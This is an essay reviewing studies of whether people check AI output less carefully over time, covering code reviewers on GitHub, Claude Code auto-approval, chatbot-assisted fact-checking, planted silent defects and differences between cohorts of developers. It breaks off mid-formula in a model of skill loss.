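People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner. They also become less willing to call an ambiguous object a target, and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed a larger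 share of the targets when targets were rare, and mind wandering accounted for most of the effect in the majority of the analyses. If that also holds for code review, a reviewer's catch rate could fall while she still opens every file and believes her standard hasn't changed.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce it, including pairing searchers up and forcing them to slow down. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and that also increased false alarms. Changing the question worked better in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*. People picked the object most similar to a target in every display, whether or not a target was present, and the effect shrank dramatically. A code reviewer could try asking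 "Which line is most likely to be wrong?" instead of "Is anything wrong?", although code is very different from the displays in these experiments.

### Rare errors can also make people stricter

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people may widen a category when its members become rare. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. Those students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier rejected. In another experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics board. When unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have approved before.

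The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, or told them to be consistent. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants seems to have weakened it but did not remove it. The effect also ran in reverse, with people calling fewer of the ambiguous dots blue when blue dots became more common.

For AI review, this predicts that people will become stricter as errors become rarer. A clumsy variable name that a developer ignored in 2024, when the code around it was full of bugs, may look like a defect to her in 2026. If its consequences haven't changed, her new strictness is also drift. The reverse result is more worrying, because it suggests that reviewers would become more tolerant as bad code became more common, just when they should object more.

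### Finding an error and recognising one

Both findings can be true of the same reviewer because finding an error is different from deciding whether something is an error. To catch a bug in a 400-line change, a developer has to read the right line carefully and then judge it to be wrong. The people in Levari's experiments only had to judge, because they were shown each dot or proposal.

Suppose errors become rare, and the chance that a code reviewer reads a given line carefully falls from 80% to 50%, while the chance that she objects to a borderline fault she has read rises from 50% to 70%. Her catch rate for borderline faults then falls slightly, from 40% to 35%. Her catch rate for obvious bugs falls from 80% to 50%, because she already recognised every one she read and stricter judgement can't improve on that. In Levari's dot experiments, people also changed their judgements mainly of the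 ambiguous dots. Her review comments could get fussier while she misses more of the serious bugs.

That explanation is incomplete. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that people who only have to judge can shift in either direction. They analysed 51 people who did the dot task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Each time, blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the original experiment. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue and missed some that were clearly blue.

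| Task | Feedback | What happens when targets are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target in a crowded display (Dewis and colleagues) | None | People miss more targets |
| Judge one item at a time (Levari and colleagues; Lyu and colleagues) | None | People usually count more borderline items as targets |
| Judge one item at a time (Lyu and colleagues) | After every answer | People count fewer items as targets and miss more |

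Lyu and colleagues suggest that without feedback, people notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too reluctant to say it, and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms, and become more cautious about saying it.

A code reviewer who objects to something harmless will probably hear from the code's author the same day, but if she misses a bug, she may hear about it months later or never. On Lyu's account, a reviewer whose colleagues dispute her needless comments should object less as errors become rarer, while one whose comments nobody answers may object more. This is a guess, because the experiment compared complete feedback with no feedback, and the researchers say the effects of intermittent feedback are unknown.

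### From a single sitting to a career

Most participants in these experiments were students or paid online volunteers who judged dots, letters or film trivia. Professional reviewers have more experience and more at stake, which might protect them from this effect.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect radiologists from the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. A much higher percentage of the cancers were missed in ordinary work than in this session. The session may have differed from a normal working day in other ways,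 so rarity might not explain the whole gap. By contrast, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Still, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in airport screeners and drivers too, so it would be surprising if code reviewers were immune.

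The evidence that professionals widen their categories is much weaker. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners missed more matches when matches were rare and they received feedback, but showed no shift in either direction without feedback. A prediction that experienced developers will become stricter as AI improves therefore depends mostly on studies of students judging dots, faces and short research proposals.

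None of these studies followed the same people for years, which a claim about careers would require. Field data on reviewers cover months or years of real work, but researchers can't control how often errors occur in it. Testing whether a developer checks more after a few weeks of visibly faulty output would help connect the two kinds of evidence. She should check more if she had been checking less because she had recently seen few errors, although seeing many faults might also make her more tolerant of borderline ones. If she has lost the skill to find errors, seeing more of them may make her willing to check but won't, by itself, restore her old catch rate.

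## Whether reviewers check less as they get used to AI

A lot of code review happens in public on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone can see who reviewed a public pull request, what they decided and what they wrote, so researchers can follow the same people through months of real work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this to find out whether people become more lenient towards AI-written code as they review more of it. Reviewers do seem to become more lenient, but it is much harder to say why.

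### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

The study uses pull requests that AI coding agents submitted between January and July 2025. A coding agent is an AI tool that carries out programming tasks largely by itself, such as GitHub Copilot or Devin. The analysis covers 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. The median reviewer did 17.

A GitHub reviewer can approve a change, ask for changes, or comment without deciding either way. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and split them in half. Reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half. The gap is wider between the first and last tenths of people's reviews:

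| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without deciding | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments fell by 22% and words by 28%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their number of comments most. The rank correlation between the two changes was −0.556, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment fewer per review than before, while those whose approval rate barely changed wrote about as many as before.

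These averages hide a lot of variation. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

### Better code, longer queues or habit

The paper gives three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, in which case their trust was justified. They may have had too much to review and approved changes to clear the queue. Or they may have habituated, becoming so used to code that turned out fine that they stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, but accept that they can't rule out justified trust.

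The study has no measure of code quality, which is a serious problem because all four of the main agents improved or at least changed during 2025. One of its indirect tests checks whether approvals rose with the date, as they should if the agents were getting better, or with the number of agent pull requests a person had already reviewed. Experience predicted approval, and the date added almost nothing. But a person's review count can only rise as time passes, so the two are hard to separate, especially with 17 reviews. Reviewers may also have improved the code themselves, for example by writing clearer instructions for their agents as they gained experience.

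In another test, among people who reviewed work from more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Copilot (9.8 points), Codex (9.4) and Devin (8.7). This suggests that the reviewers changed, rather than one agent. But the result would be similar if all three agents had improved together. The samples were also small, and the approval rate for a fourth agent, Cursor, fell by about ten points.

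One test compares AI-written code with code that people wrote for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1% and the rate for agents' code was about ten points higher, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

That is evidence against general carelessness, but the mix of work may have changed. If developers gave the agents more of the easy jobs and kept the hard ones, approval rates would rise for agents and fall for people even if everyone reviewed as before. The agents' pull requests didn't get shorter overall, but length doesn't reliably show how difficult a change is.

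The evidence on workload is weaker. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean that the queue was growing or that reviewers had stopped treating agents' pull requests as urgent. Most of that time was probably waiting, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading. If overloaded reviewers were approving changes to get rid of them, longer waits should coincide with more approvals, but the correlation was only 0.08 and not statistically significant.

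### What a comment count measures

The case for habituation therefore depends mainly on the comments. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely, so a fall in comments points to habituation. But if the code had improved, inspecting it less would also be justified.

Reviewers may also comment less while checking just as carefully, because better code gives them less to comment on. They usually have fewer complaints about changes they approve. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, the share that did not end in approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, a relative drop of 20%. If people commented only on changes they didn't approve, and wrote as many comments on each of those as before, comments per review would also drop by 20%, close to the actual drop of 22%.

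People also comment on changes they approve, so this can't explain quite so much of the fall, but it does show that the comment count adds little evidence beyond the approval rate. The correlation of −0.556 has the same weakness, because a reviewer who starts approving more changes would probably write fewer comments whatever her reason for approving them.

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed up on the same 400 reviewers by examining the comments themselves. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, so the fall in words came almost entirely from people writing fewer comments. The comments mentioned specific pieces of code about as often as before, and a similar share asked a question or called for a change (73% at first and 71% at the end).

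Reviewers' comments did not become vaguer, as they might have if reviewers had started to skim. This is only mild evidence against habituation, because a reviewer who misses three faults out of four can still write an excellent comment about the fourth.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* did find a subtler change. It used a language model to compare the meanings of comments, and most reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would predict. But the change varied from reviewer to reviewer, and they may just have been discussing different code. Approval rates also tended to change before comments became more or less technical, so a company that hopes to spot careless reviewing early from the wording of comments would probably notice it too late.

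The most important gap is that neither paper tracked whether the approved code turned out to have bugs, so their results can't distinguish justified trust from drifting standards.

### Fewer permissions, more interruptions

Besides reading a finished pull request, a developer can also check an agent's work by supervising it as it runs. By default, Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, asks for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can turn on auto-approval to let it act without asking.

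Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience, using records from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

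Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee Claude as they gain experience, rather than stop overseeing it. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

People who turn off an AI agent's permission requests may not be checking less, partly because the requests may never have been much of a check. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that on tasks with dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests. A developer who clicks "yes" forty times without reading loses little by turning them off. If she reads the finished code instead, she may be checking more than before.

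However, the interruptions are weaker evidence of careful supervision than they seem. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and found that users were correcting it or supplying missing technical context in only 32% of them. In another 17%, users stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had got what they needed. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they stop Claude to correct or inform it in about 3% of turns. In the 91% of turns that they don't interrupt, they may be watching closely or not watching at all.

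Both trends may have other causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. Every new user starts with auto-approval off, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people finding a setting they would have preferred on the first day. Anthropic itself points out both possibilities.

The figures may also partly reflect differences between people. To reach 750 sessions within about five months of signing up, someone has to average around five sessions a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have liked auto-approval from the start, while more cautious users may never reach 750 sessions. The published curves pool all accounts at each level of experience, so they can't show how much any one person changed.

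Anthropic also reports figures for its own staff that come closer to showing that people had good reason to check less. Between August and December, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so a session with an error that both Claude and the user missed would have counted as a success.

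### Agreeing more and feeling less sure

Outside software, the studies are smaller. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four headlines with images, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged some new items alone.

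The researchers counted phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense" in the conversations. By this measure, participants' agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last.

Participants had good reason to agree with the chatbot. The researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, and participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with its help. Someone who notices that a chatbot keeps being right ought to agree with it more. What matters for drift is whether participants would also have accepted wrong answers, and the study can't show that. Participants also didn't question the chatbot less. Phrases that challenged it or asked for its reasons went from 12.8% to 17.7% and then 15.6%.

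When participants judged new items alone, right after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. This suggests that much of the decline came from tiredness or a short-lived habit of relying on the chatbot, rather than a lasting loss of skill.

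Even that is uncertain because no group did the same tasks without AI for four weeks, and people may have become bored with judging headlines. Of the 105 who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, so the remaining 67 may not be typical. The researchers also used participants' written answers to sort them into types, including "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers", but they illustrated both of these types with the same person's answers.

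*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university campus over about six months. The share of respondents who said they felt able to check the correctness of answers to complex problems, including answers from AI, fell from 65.0% in the first survey to 59.1% in the last.

That apparent decline in people's ability to check AI almost disappears when the percentages are converted to numbers of people, about 13 of 20 in the first wave and 13 of 22 in the last. The figure was higher in the wave between them, at 72.7%. The sample also changed between waves, with students making up 43% of the first and 61% of the last, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The fall was larger for merely difficult problems, from 85.7% to 68.1%, but the same limitations apply.

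Confidence is also an odd thing to treat as a standard, because someone who has caught an AI in a few subtle mistakes may feel less able to check its answers and so check them more carefully. Overconfidence would be a bigger concern, and the survey contains a hint of it. On the hardest of four maths problems, the share of people who thought their solution was correct rose from 63.6% to 93.8%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about half. This would be a striking case of unjustified trust if a larger study that followed the same people found the same pattern.

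### What makes people look harder

All of these studies look for a trend, but one person's checking can also vary a lot within a single day. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. People said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time and when the task didn't interest them. They also checked less once the AI had been doing well, as one described: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless".

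These habits make the GitHub results harder to interpret. A reviewer could approve more and comment less because her later pull requests were less important or because she had less time for them, even if her standard for important changes stayed the same. The study did not measure the stakes of the pull requests or reviewers' interest in them.

The interviewees also differed in whether they noticed that they were cutting corners. One knew, and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards, like the person whose AI cited an article that didn't exist. In terms of shifting baselines, somebody who skims a change and feels guilty about it still has the old reference point, while somebody with personal amnesia would see nothing wrong with skimming. Approval rates don't show which is happening, and none of these studies included a question about what people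 used to consider a proper review.

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, failed the supplied tests in others, and in the rest had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke a requirement. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

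They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They made at least one check beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but their checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases.

In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Each would appear in a log as one check.

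Halfway through the experiment, after three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second half they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first, although the share of cases with some extra checking stayed at about 91%. They had got better at choosing checks and understanding the results. A company that logged only whether reviewers had done any extra checking would have seen no improvement, and it could miss a decline in the same way.

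The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after code that had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These results fit the interviews, in which people said that an obvious mistake had made them pay more attention, and suggest that the effect wears off very quickly.

But those 11 cases came from only six people. Participants also fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same half, so if the failure's effect had only worn off, they should have gone back to fixing about 39%, not 9%. Chance or harder tasks probably explain part of the drop (the share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task). A visible failure may well restore attention for a while, but this experiment is weak evidence of how long.

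Participants' previous experience with AI agents also had no clear relationship with how many silent defects they fixed, while their skill in Python did. With 36 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it at least measured directly what reviewers catch.

### Why none of this establishes drift

The GitHub and Claude Code records make it fairly likely that many people make fewer visible checks as they gain experience with AI agents. That isn't enough to call it drift, because the studies that covered weeks or months didn't measure how many AI errors people let through. Dissanayake and colleagues did measure this, using defects they had planted, but they watched each person for only one session. Combining the studies doesn't solve the problem, because their people, tools and tasks differed.

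GitHub's records could help show whether reviewers miss more bugs as they get used to AI. When somebody fixes a bug, researchers can often trace it to the change that introduced it and see who approved that change. They could then compare the bugs in each reviewer's early and late approvals of AI-written code of similar difficulty. If the late approvals contained more bugs, that would be much better evidence of drift than a fall in comments, although the comparison would leave out bugs that nobody has found. It also wouldn't show whether reviewers had lost skill, had too little time or had picked up their colleagues' habits. And since most of these reviewers probably learned to program before coding agents existed, researchers could infer little from the result about people who have never worked without them.

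## Whether people trained with AI hold lower standards than those trained before it

A company's standard for trusting AI output can fall far even if no one person's standard falls much, because people who remember the old standard leave and newcomers take the current one as normal. Ecologists have found some evidence of a similar process in how people remember birds and fish. There is much less evidence from AI-assisted work, and some of it suggests the opposite.

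### How turnover could hide a fall in checking

Suppose a company has 100 code reviewers, loses 15% of them each year and replaces everyone who leaves. If everyone is equally likely to leave, 44 of the original reviewers remain after five years (0.85⁵) and 20 after ten (0.85¹⁰). People who never saw the original way of working become the majority early in the fifth year.

Suppose the original reviewers spent 60 minutes on a typical change, and each of three later cohorts settles for 10% less review time than was normal when it joined. Review time falls to 54 minutes, then 49, then 44. The total fall is 27% (1 − 0.9³), though no cohort saw a fall of more than 10%.

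This illustration uses an invented 10% figure and doesn't explain why anyone would check less. Fish stocks can fall regardless of what young scientists consider normal, but reviewers decide how much they check. If each cohort copied the level of checking it found, that level would stay the same. Something else has to lower it, such as tighter deadlines or a long run of good output. Turnover then removes the people most likely to notice the decline.

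The share of staff who remember unaided work may also fall more slowly than the illustration implies. Recent hires often leave sooner than long-serving staff, and companies don't always replace a veteran with a beginner. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, cites figures from the job site Indeed for May 2026 showing that entry-level postings were 7.5% lower than a year earlier and senior postings were 14.7% higher. People with more than ten years' experience submitted 30% of applications for entry-level jobs. If a company hires them, its newcomers will remember unaided work and may question its short reviews.

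### The two records a cohort claim needs

Papworth's test from ecology compares what people remember with independent counts. To apply it here, a company would need a record of how much checking its reviewers used to do. Suppose its logs show that reviews averaged 60 minutes in 2021 and 30 minutes in 2026. Newer developers who say reviews have always taken 30 minutes have generational amnesia. A veteran who says reviews used to take two hours has a memory illusion.

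But newcomers who are wrong about the past can still be right to spend 30 minutes checking. Checking matters only for the errors it prevents, so to know whether 30 minutes is enough, the company also needs an independent record of how often and how badly the AI was wrong at each date. Ecologists can usually skip this step because they care about the fall in starling numbers itself.

Fish stocks mostly declined, so a young scientist with a lower baseline underestimated a real loss. AI tools have improved, which makes it harder to judge whether a newer user's standard is too low. A veteran who formed her opinion of the tools in 2023 may still be looking for the mistakes they made then, while a colleague who has only used the tools of 2026 may know better what goes wrong now. If he checks less than she does, his standard may be too low, or hers may be out of date.

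### Why age, period and cohort are hard to separate

Even with both records, a gap between newcomers and veterans would have several possible causes. People may check more as they gain experience, which researchers call an age effect. Everyone may change at once because of a new tool or a heavier workload, which is a period effect. Or people who started in different years may keep different standards throughout their careers, which is a cohort effect. The trouble is that

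entry year = calendar year − years of experience

so anyone who knows two of these numbers also knows the third.

Suppose a 2026 survey finds that developers with two years' experience spend 20 minutes on a review, while those with ten years spend 30. The first group entered the field in 2024 and the second in 2016. The difference could come from the second group's eight more years of practice or from their having started before AI.

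Repeating the survey might not separate the effect of experience from that of entry year. Suppose that in 2031, developers with two years' experience again spend 20 minutes and those with ten years again spend 30. People could be adding 1.25 minutes for each year of experience, with entry year making no difference. But the results would be the same if experience had no effect, each year's entrants spent 1.25 minutes less than the previous year's entrants in any given calendar year, and everyone added 1.25 minutes every calendar year, perhaps because bugs were becoming more expensive.

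This isn't a quirk of the example. Suppose checking depends on all three in a straight line:

checking = a × experience + b × calendar year + c × entry year

Replacing entry year with calendar year minus experience gives

checking = (a − c) × experience + (b + c) × calendar year

Researchers can estimate a − c and b + c from the data, but not a, b or c separately. Adding 1 to both a and c and subtracting 1 from b changes none of the predictions, so a bigger survey wouldn't help researchers tell the two versions apart. They need outside knowledge, such as good reason to believe that one of the effects is zero.

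The problem only affects steady trends. If everyone who started after a certain date checked much less than everyone who started just before it, the sudden break would show up in the data. But AI tools spread gradually, so no single entry year separates people who trained with AI from people who trained without it. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of the developers in its annual survey used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

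### Beginners report more trust

The same survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, covers trust in AI output and had more than 49,000 participants in 2025. According to Talent500's *Developers Remain Skeptical About AI Output*, 6.1% of beginners highly trusted AI output, compared with 2.5% of highly experienced developers and 3.1% of respondents overall. About 20% of veteran developers highly distrusted it, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*.

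Beginners were more than twice as likely as veterans to highly trust AI, as the cohort explanation predicts. But only about 6% of beginners highly trusted it. Beginners may also give AI easier tasks, which it gets right more often. And a single survey can't show whether today's beginners will become as wary as today's veterans after ten years of fixing bugs.

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in AI's accuracy fell from 40% to 29% among all respondents. Turnover can't explain so large a change in so short a time, and more trusting newcomers would have raised the average. Something probably affected developers of all cohorts at once. It may have been AI answers that were "almost right, but not quite", which were the most common frustration in the survey.

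The 2026 survey seems at first to show a spectacular reversal. Stack Overflow (2026) says that more than 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI output, up from 31% the year before. But the 2026 survey offered a different set of answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
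| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI under some condition. A developer who trusts it only when she can easily verify the output might have said in 2025 that she distrusted its accuracy, even if her view hasn't changed since. The 2025 figure is also uncertain, since Stack Overflow has given it as 29%, 31% and, in a passage that ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes, 33%. The share of respondents with a favourable view of AI tools is probably a better guide, and it rose only from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026.

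The 2026 trust figures also pool beginners and veterans. Stack Overflow publishes each person's responses, so researchers can compare answers by experience, but they would have trouble following cohorts from earlier years. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the 2026 survey changed its question about AI use and no longer asked whether respondents were developers by profession. People also choose whether to take part, so the beginners who answer one year may be quite different from those who answer the next.

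Trust is also a poor measure of how much checking people require before they accept AI output. Someone can trust a tool and still test everything it produces, or distrust it and approve its work anyway. A smaller Stack Overflow survey from early 2026, reported in *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), gives slightly better evidence of what people do. Experienced developers still went to technical documentation first, while AI could be the first step for people in early or mid-career. That suggests a difference in habits, although only 1% of respondents relied on AI alone.

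### Unaided coding and the habit of checking

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who did "vibe coding" about checking AI output. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. A third of those surveyed were professional developers, a third were novices who had taken courses or built small projects, and a third were non-developers with no formal training.

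About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-written code before using it. Novices most often said they checked it "often", and non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never did. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, so they were similarly aware of the risks but responded to them differently.

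The professionals' higher standard is less clear in the other answers. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they agreed with the statements "I run AI-generated code without checking it first" and "I trust AI-generated code even when I don't fully understand it". If professionals checked much more than the others, they should have disagreed more strongly with the first statement.

Professionals may also have had better reasons to check. About 69% of them used vibe coding for work, compared with 28% of non-developers, who mostly used it for hobbies and personal projects. Someone who doesn't check a program that sorts her holiday photos may have the same standard as a professional who checks a payment system.

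In a follow-up analysis, Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long people had been vibe coding and how many hours a week they coded with and without it. Being a professional no longer predicted checking, but hours of unaided coding did. Each step up a six-step scale of those hours multiplied the odds of checking more often by 1.15, so going from bottom to top would roughly double them.

This suggests that still doing some work without AI may matter more than job title. If so, a newcomer who still writes some code by hand might check as much as a veteran, and a veteran who has stopped might check less. But the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 1.31, so the true effect could be almost nothing. The interval for professionals compared with non-developers runs from 0.83 to 2.34, so the difference between those groups could also be large. Causation could also run the other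 way, because people who don't trust AI may both check more and write more of their own code.

The three groups did not divide people by when they trained. They were of broadly similar age, and a "novice" could be a 45-year-old who took a programming course before AI tools existed. When the researchers asked people to classify themselves twice, about four weeks apart, only 74% of those whose answers they could match chose the same group both times. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of how much they check, and developers can misjudge even how much faster AI makes them.

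### Fewer alternatives in radiation planning

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed cancer specialists for a year after their hospital system introduced an AI tool that drafts radiation treatment plans. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and 5 workshops, and ran 52 sessions in which staff described their thinking as they worked.

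Several dosimetrists explored fewer alternatives than before. One who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan, saying, "It looks good enough." A physicist said the AI's suggestions had all begun to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect.

The dosimetrist had ten years' experience and the physicist had 21, so these changes happened within individual careers. They fit personal drift better than a difference between cohorts, and they suggest that learning the work without this tool doesn't guarantee a stable standard.

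Even so, drift is only one possible explanation. Planning became 15% faster, and the plans got slightly better on the hospital's measures. If the AI's first draft was as good as the best of four plans made by hand, making fewer alternatives was justified. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask dosimetrists to make the skipped alternatives for a sample of patients, and ask independent experts to compare them with the plans the hospital used.

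Ehsan and colleagues report that veterans seemed to know when to distrust the tool, while less experienced staff sometimes felt too secure, even in complex cases. One doctor with 20 years' experience, for example, ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. From this they infer that the harm is likely to fall on people who lacked strong skills before they began using AI, such as newer dosimetrists who have not fully learned to plan by hand.

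The study didn't measure whether people trained with AI hold lower standards than those trained before it, though the worry is sensible. It could hardly have done so, because it covered the tool's first twelve months and every participant had at least two years' experience, so none had started their career with the tool. The less experienced staff may have trusted it too much simply because they had seen fewer difficult cases, which would also have been true of junior staff in 2010.

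### The newcomers who did not fail more often

The best comparison of people who started at different times found no sign that the newer group did worse. It comes from *Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026), which studies Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from data. In some competitions, entrants submit a program and Kaggle runs it on data they haven't seen. Some programs crash and receive no score, and Yao uses these failed runs to compare newer and earlier members.

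Yao groups entrants by the date of their first submission. The earliest cohort started between 2015 and 2018. The AI-era cohort started on or after 29 June 2021, when GitHub Copilot came out, and a transition cohort started in between. Before writing the analysis code, Yao recorded a prediction that failure rates would rise from one cohort to the next.

When Yao compared people only with others in the same competition, AI-era entrants had an excess failure rate of −0.3 percentage points, which is practically zero. The excess in the raw figures was 5.6 points because the newer entrants had been entering competitions in which everyone's programs failed more often.

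For example, suppose 10% of programs fail in an easy competition and 20% fail in a hard one, whoever writes them. If veterans submit 20% of their programs to the hard competition, their overall failure rate is 12%. If newcomers submit 76% of their programs to the hard competition, their overall rate is 17.6%. The newcomers look worse by 5.6 percentage points, although they do as well as the veterans in each competition.

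Newcomers to Kaggle didn't fail more often than earlier participants, despite two disadvantages. Within a competition, people who joined later have had less time on the site, so inexperience alone should have led to more failures. The earlier participants who still compete are also unusually good. Among people who competed before the AI era, only 7.8% of those without a medal competed again during it, compared with 56.6% of those with six or more.

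The same two problems could mislead a company that compares its own reviewers. If it gives newcomers the safer changes, they will probably approve more and comment less, even if they hold the same standard as everyone else. And the veterans who remain after ten years may be the most careful of their cohort, so comparing them with all the recent hires would make the older cohort look more careful than it was.

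However, Yao's study measures performance rather than oversight, since a failed run doesn't show how much the author checked the program. Newcomers might check less and still avoid crashes if AI wrote most of their code and rarely made the mistakes that cause them. Yao could not test this, because Kaggle's records don't show who used AI. Crashes are also obvious, unlike the silent defects that matter most for oversight.

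The result is still evidence against the cohort explanation. If people who started with AI were much more careless in ways that affected their work, some of that carelessness should probably have shown up as failed runs. Yao also tested whether people whose submission patterns looked more AI-like did worse in competitions that run the entrant's program than in those that only score uploaded predictions, and found no meaningful difference.

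### A model in which juniors fall behind

Catrinescu's mathematical model describes a firm where seniors do the work that needs judgement and juniors do the work that already has written instructions. The model covers skills and staffing and contains nothing about checking, but its treatment of skill can show what a cohort gap would require.

Catrinescu takes the basic equation from an earlier model of a single worker by Caosun and Aral. With full skill set at 1, it is

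dS/dt = κ[(1 − u) − S]

Here S is skill, u is how intensively the worker uses AI (from 0 to 1), and κ is the rate of learning and forgetting, which Catrinescu sets at 0.2 a year. Skill moves towards 1 − u, so a person who never uses AI approaches full skill, while one with a u of 0.3 levels off at 0.7.

Juniors join at a skill of 0.2 and count as senior at 0.9, which takes about ten years without AI. A tenth of the junior pool turns over each year, so beginners constantly pull its average down. The average settles at

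S = [0.2 × (1 − u) + 0.1 × 0.2] / 0.3

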